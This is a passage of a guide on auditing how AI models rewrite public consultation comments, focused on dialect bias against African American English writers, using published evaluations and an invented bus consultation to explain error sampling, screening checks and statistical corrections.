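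Merging small groups makes the table tidier but can hide the problem the audit is meant to find. Combining Jamaican Creole with AAE because most speakers of both are Black would repeat the mistake of using ethnicity as a proxy for dialect. A merged group makes sense only if its members' language is likely to cause similar model errors. If the authority can't find anyone who knows a variety, it should enter "not checked" in the table, because a blank or a zero would look like a good result.

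### A government test for demographic bias

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, published in December 2025, is an unusually detailed public test of whether a consultation tool works equally well for different groups. The department developed the tool with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on about 200,000 live responses. The tool generates a list of themes, then labels each response with those it mentions. It does not rewrite comments, so the evaluation measures accuracy on a task that would come after rewriting, not whether rewriting preserves meaning.

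The bias test used about 1,200 people recruited online, who answered three questions and described themselves by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. Crowd-workers labelled the answers with themes, and a theme counted as correct when at least two of three annotators chose it. For each answer, the researchers calculated F1, the score that combines precision and recall, by comparing the tool's labels with the human ones. They then ran a regression, a method that estimates how the score varies with each characteristic while holding the others constant:

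F1 of an answer = starting value + effects of the respondent's characteristics + effect of the question + unexplained variation

The researchers found no evidence of systematic bias. The characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in F1. Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents scored slightly higher than white respondents, by less than 3 percentage points, but the pattern was inconsistent across individual questions. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the regression included 15 comparisons.

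This is reassuring about the groups that the sample covered well. However, only 7 respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or over, so the researchers couldn't analyse either group separately. They grouped the seven with people whose highest qualification was a GCSE (an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16) or equivalent, making a group of 76. If the tool's F1 had been 30 points lower for the seven, the average for the 76 would have fallen by less than 3 points.

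The result for language is also less certain than "no bias found" suggests. The 129 people whose main language was not English scored about 1 point lower, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to about 3 points higher. They had also signed up for online research in English, so they were probably more comfortable writing English than many people who respond to consultations. The department acknowledges that its recruits may not represent the public.

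The department names language differences as the main way bias could enter, but its regression compares demographic groups. The 270 or so Black respondents may have written mostly in standard English, and the department does not report how many answers contained dialect. The human labels are also a weak point, because if the annotators and the tool both misunderstood a dialect expression, they could choose the same wrong theme and the tool would still score well on that answer. The department warns that the annotators' biases may have affected the labels.

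In its review of earlier research, the department notes that Ashwin and colleagues found no consistent pattern of bias across groups, codes and models. So even a sound result on three questions doesn't show that the tool will be unbiased in a different consultation. Each authority needs to test for bias again on its own comments, with its own model and prompt.

### Why the same tool scored 0.75 and 0.93

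The evaluation reports an average F1 of 0.75 for theme labelling in a blind test, in which people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The test covered 9,098 responses, mostly from crowd-workers, to 11 questions. The average F1 was 0.93 in live pilots, in which researchers looked at the tool's labels for 720 responses to seven questions and changed any they disagreed with. Six of those questions were about booking driving tests, and one was from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine.

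People who see a label first tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong, which the department calls anchoring bias. This probably explains part of the difference between the scores. But the questions, responses and themes also differed. People wrote the list of themes for the blind test, whereas the tool generated the list for the pilots and people reviewed it. The figures don't show how much each difference mattered, so they don't establish that seeing the labels added 18 points.

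For an audit of rewrites, the blind design, in which judges interpret the originals before seeing the rewrites, is the safer one to copy. Every group's judges should follow it, because a comparison between groups is unfair if only the AAE judges do.

### What a stated job changed, and what spelling errors did not

In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise the same comment differently depending on who seems to have written it. They took 182 comments on two proposed US environmental rules, removed any signs of the writer's identity, and added a name and a job at the start. The job was either "financial analyst" or "street vendor", and the names suggested different races and genders. Eight models summarised every version with the instruction "Summarize this public comment".

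Gender made no difference, and the apparent effects of race depended on which names were used. The writer's job affected the summaries from all eight models. When the writer was a street vendor, the summaries were about 1% less similar to the original, and their reading level was 0.7 of a school grade lower. These average differences are small, but a few individual cases were serious. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no name or job attached, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the model wrote, "No further substantive feedback was provided."

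Kim and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which can miss a reversed claim or a changed tense, so the 1% figure is not an error rate. They also tested summaries, which have to leave things out, whereas a rewrite should keep everything. Still, as a precaution, an authority can easily leave names, jobs and addresses from the form out of the rewriting prompt. When a participant mentions her job in the comment itself, the rewrite has to keep it. An auditor can then test for bias by changing only the job and having adjudicators compare the two rewrites.

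In another part of the experiment, the researchers introduced mistakes such as misspellings, missing articles, wrong prepositions and wrong verb forms into the less well-written comments, at a rate of 2 to 2.5 per 100 words. The summaries hardly changed. The researchers suggest that agencies probably don't need to correct spelling and grammar before a model summarises comments. If this also holds for sorting comments into themes, an authority could leave misspelled standard English as it is. That would avoid many of the 340 serious errors that rewriting causes in the largest group, but it would not help AAE writers.

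A model that handles bad grammar well may still make errors on dialect. A mistake in standard English usually has an obvious correction that restores the meaning. If someone writes "The 14 were late when I had work", the model can correctly change "were" to "was". "The 14 be late when I got work" contains no mistake in AAE, but a model that treats *be* as another wrong verb form will also write "was late", which changes the meaning. Repairing verbs this way could therefore produce a good score on injected errors and a serious error in AAE.

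The amount of unfamiliar grammar differs too. Kim and colleagues' comments were at least 50 words long, so a model had plenty of ordinary text around each mistake. The comment about the 14 has eight words, and the complaint depends on one of them. An auditor testing how a model handles a dialect needs comments in that dialect and judges who understand them.

### A model table for the published report

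The table below uses the invented sample. "Unclear" means the adjudicators could not tell what the participant meant and the authority could not reach her to ask.

| Speaker group (invented) | Comments received | Pairs judged | Serious errors | Unclear | Error rate (95% interval) | Gap from largest group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 2,400 | 300 | 24 | 9 | 8.0% (5.4% to 11.6%) | 7.0 points (3.8 to 10.7) |
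| Second-language writers | 3,600 | 300 | 12 | 6 | 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) | 3.0 points (0.5 to 5.9) |
| Largest group | 34,000 | 300 | 3 | 1 | 1.0% (0.3% to 2.9%) | – |
| Jamaican Creole (also in the largest group) | 40 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 40, all comments judged | Too few to compare |
| All comments, weighted | 40,000 | 900 | – | – | 1.7% (1.1% to 3.3%) | – |

The authority should print these notes under the table:

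- **Groups:** how the authority assigned comments to groups, how often that method is wrong, and how many participants did not answer any question about language.
- **Sample:** how it chose the pairs, and how it weighted the overall rate. The extra check of all 40 Jamaican Creole comments is not part of the random sample of 900.
- **Judges:** which varieties they speak, how often two judges agreed on errors in each group, and whether they interpreted the original before seeing the rewrite.
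- **Unclear comments:** the error rates count these as not wrong. If all nine in the AAE sample were errors, the AAE rate would be 11%.
- **System:** the model, the prompt and the dates of the rewrites, because the error rates may not hold after any of these changes.

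## Combining the checks in a large consultation and acting on the results

In the invented bus consultation, the authority can use a random sample of 300 comments in African American English (AAE) to estimate how often the model misreads the dialect, but the sample contains only about 24 of the 192 serious errors. To correct more of them, the authority needs checks it can run on every AAE comment. These checks all miss errors, so it also needs human judgments to estimate how many they miss.

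### What each check costs and catches

In the table, (M) marks entries based on published measurements, usually of a related task, and (R) marks entries based on reasoning. The computing costs are guesses based on the government consultation in which sorting 50,000 responses cost £240, about half a penny each.

| Check | Cost per comment | Comments reached | Catches | Misses | Dependence on the rewriting model |
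|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off in the submission form | A minute of the participant's time, plus staff time for edits (R) | Most (R) | Meanings only the author knows (R) | Changes the author overlooks or prefers (M) | None, unless the model also writes the questions (R) |
| Similarity score | Under a penny (R) | All (R) | Large cuts, additions, changes of subject (R) | Swapped names and other small changes of meaning (M) | Some, through shared gaps in training (R) |
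| Entailment model or language-model judge | About a penny (R) | All (R) | Reversed positions, added facts, lost conditions (R) | Errors in grammar that it also misreads (R) | High, since models from different developers share some misreadings (M) |
| Round trip | A penny or two (R) | All AAE comments, but not those of second-language writers (R) | Errors that remain after translation back, such as "was late" (R) | Errors that the second translation hides (M) | Highest when one model translates both ways (R) |
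| Two adjudicators | Six minutes of skilled reading (R) | A few hundred (R) | Misread grammar, sarcasm, lost urgency (R) | Features they don't know (M) | None, if they interpret the original first (R) |

Every entry under "Catches" rests on reasoning, so an authority should test its checks on its own comments before relying on them.

### What it takes for people to read everything

The largest published example of people checking a consultation tool is Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a UK government team, tested its tool Consult on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits. Reviewers, 125 in total, checked the theme labels on 87,738 responses. Two reviewers read each of 17,000 responses and one read each of the rest, for a total of 104,738 readings. The median reading took 19 seconds. At that pace the work would take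 about 550 hours, but the real total was probably higher because long responses raise the average above the median.

Checking a rewrite is slower than checking a label, because an adjudicator has to interpret the original before she sees the rewrite. At three minutes each, reading all 40,000 comments in the bus consultation once would take 2,000 hours, but reading the 2,400 AAE comments once would take only 120. Five judges could do that in 24 hours each, so the hard part for a group of this size is finding judges who know the dialect.

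Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, with an F1 of 0.816, while two reviewers gave the same response identical labels 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, so anchoring bias may have raised their agreement with the tool. The two comparisons also come from different phases, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes in between. For one set of responses, which came from a campaign website, Consult's F1 against reviewers rose from about 0.42 to 0.46 in the first phase to about 0.86 in the second.

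The evaluation tested theme labels, their effect on the ranking of themes, and whether performance differed by disability status. It found almost no difference by disability status. Reviewers changed the labels on 27.0% of responses from disabled people and 27.6% of those from people who reported no disability. The evaluation did not test rewriting, dialect, or whether reviewers understood what they read.

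Its ranking test also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. In the bus consultation, that would exclude any complaint made by fewer than 2,000 people, even one raised by four-fifths of the AAE writers if nobody else mentioned it.

In an earlier evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), six Scottish Government reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. They wanted to check only a share of responses in future but did not yet trust the tool's output enough to do so. A screen followed by human checks of a sample can provide evidence for deciding whether to reduce checking, as long as the authority knows how well the screen works.

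### Testing the checks with planted and natural errors

An auditor plants an error by taking a rewrite that adjudicators have found faithful and changing its meaning. For example, she might change "The 14 is usually late" to "The 14 was late", or remove the condition from "Move the stop if you put a bench there". She can test as many errors of each kind as she likes. She then runs every check on both the altered rewrites and unaltered copies, because a check that flags nearly everything would also flag nearly every planted error.

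Testing a check only on planted errors can overstate how well it works, as Venkat and Anjali (2026) show in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* They studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers when its confidence score is low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. Fixed rules could detect four of the kinds, and the system withheld every answer containing one of these. It withheld 70% to 90% of answers containing the other kinds, which needed a language model's judgment. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself.

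Even 43.7% sounds better than it is, because the system also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. The unaltered copies revealed the same problem, since it had already withheld between 33% and 42% of them. (A language model decided which answers were correct, and people checked only ten of its decisions in a pilot.)

Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, tested a task closer to rewriting. A model restated arguments for and against controversial proposals, and a classifier looked for arguments the model had invented or dropped. The researchers measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it would rate a random faulty text as more suspicious than a random sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

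| Errors in the test | Invented arguments | Dropped arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Natural, whole argument | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| Natural, subtler | 0.851 | 0.756 |

One of the subtler errors, "consensus" becoming "unanimity", resembles many serious errors in rewrites. The classifier had been trained on planted errors, which probably helped it recognise more of them. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found a similar gap in models trained on artificial errors in summaries. Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a word-overlap measure scored 0.772 on planted inventions and 0.840 on natural ones.

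Rewrites of dialect comments give another reason to expect planted errors to overstate a check's accuracy. An auditor plants them in comments that the rewriting model interpreted correctly, and a checking model will probably interpret those comments correctly too. Natural errors occur in comments that the rewriting model misinterpreted, where a checking model is more likely to make the same mistake. Planted errors are therefore most useful when a check fails to catch them. If it misses most planted changes from "usually late" to "was late", it will almost certainly miss the natural ones.

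To measure how often a check catches errors in practice, the auditor needs natural errors from a random sample that adjudicators have read. Using errors found by another automatic check would favour checks that work in a similar way. Suppose a metric flags 12 of the 24 errors in the sample of 300 AAE comments. Its sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 69%. The auditor still needs planted errors to measure sensitivity to each kind of error, because the sample contains too few of each.

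A round trip tested on the same 24 errors might also catch 12, but if the metric had already caught 9 of those, the two checks together would catch only 15.

An auditor without adjudicators would underestimate the total by calculating it from this overlap, the way ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The calculation, 12 × 12 / 9, gives 16 errors, a third fewer than the true 24, because it wrongly assumes that the checks' mistakes are unrelated.

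### A two-stage audit of the AAE comments

A two-stage audit uses an automatic screen to find likely errors and a random sample to estimate how many the screen missed. In the invented consultation, the authority runs its screen on all 2,400 AAE comments:

1. The screen flags 240 rewrites. Adjudicators read all of them and confirm serious errors in 96.
2. The other 2,160 rewrites pass. Adjudicators read a random 200 of these and find serious errors in 9, or 4.5%.

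If 4.5% of all the rewrites that passed contain a serious error, the total is:

96 + 2,160 × 9/200 = 96 + 97.2 = about 193 errors, or 8% of AAE comments

If an authority counted only the errors that adjudicators confirmed among the flagged rewrites, it would report 96 out of 2,400, or 4%, and leave out half of the errors. Reporting the share of comments that the screen flagged, 10%, would also be wrong, because 144 of the 240 flags were false alarms.

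Only the second stage has sampling error, since the adjudicators read every flagged rewrite. The Wilson interval for 9 errors in 200 runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, or 52 to 180 errors among the 2,160. Adding the 96 confirmed errors gives a total of 148 to 276, or 6.1% to 11.5% of AAE comments. The misleading figure of 4% is well below that range. The screen's sensitivity is about 50%, but could be from 35% to 65%.

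Adjudicators should not know which rewrites the screen flagged, because they may look harder for errors in those. Mixing the 240 and the 200 pairs before handing them out keeps the flags hidden. If each pair is read twice, at three minutes per reading, the 440 pairs take 44 hours.

The screen helps the authority find more errors to correct, but it does not make the estimate more precise. The two-stage audit finds 105 errors. If the authority spent the same 44 hours on a simple random sample of 440 AAE comments, it would find only about 35, although the interval would be slightly narrower, at about 5.8% to 10.9%. Even after the 105 corrections, about 88 serious errors would remain, or 3.7% of AAE comments. If the largest group's error rate is still 1%, an AAE writer would be nearly four times as likely as a writer in that group to have her view misrecorded.

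Without the second stage, even a clean result is weak evidence that the rewrites are faithful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations with transaction agents. It concludes that without independent human data, such a result puts no upper limit on the true defect rate.

### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

The two-stage calculation belongs to a family of methods that combine many cheap labels with a few reliable ones. An early version comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Some positives are false alarms, and some people with the disease test negative. Applied to rewrites:

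flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The hypothetical screen flags 10% of AAE rewrites, catches 50% of the errors and wrongly flags about 6.5% of the faithful rewrites. The estimated error rate is therefore (10 − 6.5) / (50 − 6.5), or about 8%. This only repeats the two-stage result, because the rates come from the same audit. The formula is useful when an authority already knows how the screen performs and wants to estimate the error rate in a new batch without labelling it.

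That shortcut is risky when errors are rare. If the false alarm rate in the new batch were 8% instead of 6.5%, the correct answer from the same flag rate would be 4.8%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring false alarms in only 32 people without HIV.

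The sensitivity and false alarm rate must also come from the speaker group whose comments are being checked. In the earlier invented example, the metric with a cutoff of 70 would flag 17% of AAE rewrites. The formula then gives the correct error rate of 8% if it uses the rates for AAE, but 19% if it uses those for the largest group.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for language-model judges because it still works when the new batch has a different error rate, provided that the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. They also show that the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on human labels alone. On one benchmark, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make it more precise, but on another, GPT-4.1-mini was.

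The invented screen is far from accurate enough. If the authority estimated the screen's two rates from 300 AAE pairs, 24 of them with errors, their method would give an estimate of 8% plus or minus about 7 percentage points. The adjudicators' labels on a random sample of the same size would give a margin of about 3 points without the screen.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the automatic result by its average error in a random human-labelled sample:

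error rate = flag rate for all comments + average of (human label − automatic label) in the sample

Suppose the screen flags 30 of the 300 sampled AAE rewrites, and adjudicators find 24 errors, 12 of them among the flagged rewrites. The sample's flag rate is 10% and its error rate is 8%, so the authority subtracts 2 points from the overall flag rate, also 10%, and estimates an overall error rate of 8%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

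The method works well when automatic labels are nearly always right, because the correction then varies little from comment to comment. This invented screen misses half of the errors, and more of its alarms are false than correct, so the margin is 3.6 points, wider than the 3.1 from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) gives the automatic labels less weight when they are poor. A weight of about 0.36 suits this screen and reduces the margin to 2.8 points.

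*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this approach to choose between automatic metrics, and an authority could do the same. The hypothetical screen reduces the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error by about 15%. None of these formulas identifies which rewritten comments are wrong, so an authority that wants to correct the record still has to read the comments.

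### Acting on the results

The authority should decide before the audit what error rate it will accept and what it will do if a group's rate is higher. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept the result because the analysis is already finished.

For each of the 105 confirmed errors, the authority should withdraw the rewrite and go back to the original comment. An adjudicator has already said in her own words what the participant meant, so she can supply a correct version. Someone must also check the theme label, because the theme model based it on the faulty rewrite.

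Sometimes most of the errors have one cause. For one question in the Scottish consultation, Makinson and colleagues found that a single theme accounted for more than half of the labels that reviewers removed. Suppose that 63 of the 105 errors in the bus consultation involve remote-past *been*. The authority can explain this feature in the prompt, give examples, and rewrite all the AAE comments again. But the model may apply the new rule too widely, for example by turning "I been waiting an hour" into "I have been waiting for a long time", which loses the hour.

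Adjudicators can see both effects by comparing the old and new rewrites of the same comments. The authority must use comments that played no part in writing the new prompt. Suppose the old prompt made 24 errors in a fresh sample of 300, and the new one fixes 16 of them but adds 4. If the prompts were equally good, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time. The total falls from 24 to 12, and the four new errors show what still needs fixing.

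If repairs don't bring the rate down far enough, the authority should stop normalising the group's comments and have people who know AAE sort the originals. Sorting 2,400 comments would take 13 hours at the median pace of the Consult reviewers, although those reviewers had labels to start from. Even at a minute each, it would take 40 hours, slightly less than the two-stage audit.

The authority could instead give the originals to the theme model, but that model may misread "be late" too. The authority should first compare the model's labels for the originals and the rewrites with the labels AAE readers choose. Either option helps only with AAE comments that the authority can identify, and the classifier in the earlier example misses 480 AAE comments.

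The authority also needs to know whether the errors changed its conclusions. It can rerun the analysis with the original comments, starting with the results that matter most to the decision. In the earlier example, an official with money to improve one route might choose the 22 over the 14, although both received the same number of complaints.

OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes an Australian consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings. Staff checked the AI outputs against the original submissions and compared them with an analysis that did not use AI. The summary shows that a government can carry out these checks, but it does not report error rates or what the comparison found.

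If the conclusions stay the same, the authority should report that, but it should still correct the individual comments, because officials may quote them or use them to investigate a particular stop. The published results should give each group's error rate before and after repairs and estimate how many errors remain. Reporting only that 105 serious errors were found and corrected would falsely reassure readers, because about 88 others are still in the record.

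### Auditing again after a change

The authority needs new human labels whenever the model, the prompt or the set of comments changes, because the screen's performance may change along with the error rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's performance as sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.382 when marking answers from the Qwen 2.5 model but only 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3. In one case, using the same calibration labels to correct the results for two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

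A successful repair can make the screen less useful. Suppose a new prompt removes 80 of the 96 AAE errors that the screen catches but only 10 of the 96 it misses. Confirmed errors fall by 83%, from 96 to 16, but the true total falls by only 47%, from 192 to 102. The screen now catches only 16% of the remaining errors, so an authority that still assumed a sensitivity of 50% would estimate 32 errors instead of 102.

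A re-audit can be smaller than the original audit. In the benefits consultation, the Incubator began testing before all the responses had arrived, so it ran a "Dip Test" after the consultation closed. One reviewer checked the labels on each of 3,400 responses, 200 per question, to see whether the tool still performed as well. For rewrites, the authority would need to draw a fresh sample from each speaker group and have adjudicators interpret the originals first. If they found 8 serious errors in 200 AAE comments, the interval would run from 2.0% to 7.7%. This would suggest that the rate had fallen from an earlier 8%, but the size of the drop would remain uncertain.

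Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the authority can keep about 100 original comments with approved rewrites, run the originals through the system every week, and have an adjudicator read any new rewrite that differs from the approved one. This shows when the system's output has changed, but the authority still needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new error rate.

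The authority should store the model version, prompt and date with every rewrite. If the prompt changes during a consultation, the authority can rewrite the earlier comments with the new prompt or report separate error rates for the two batches.
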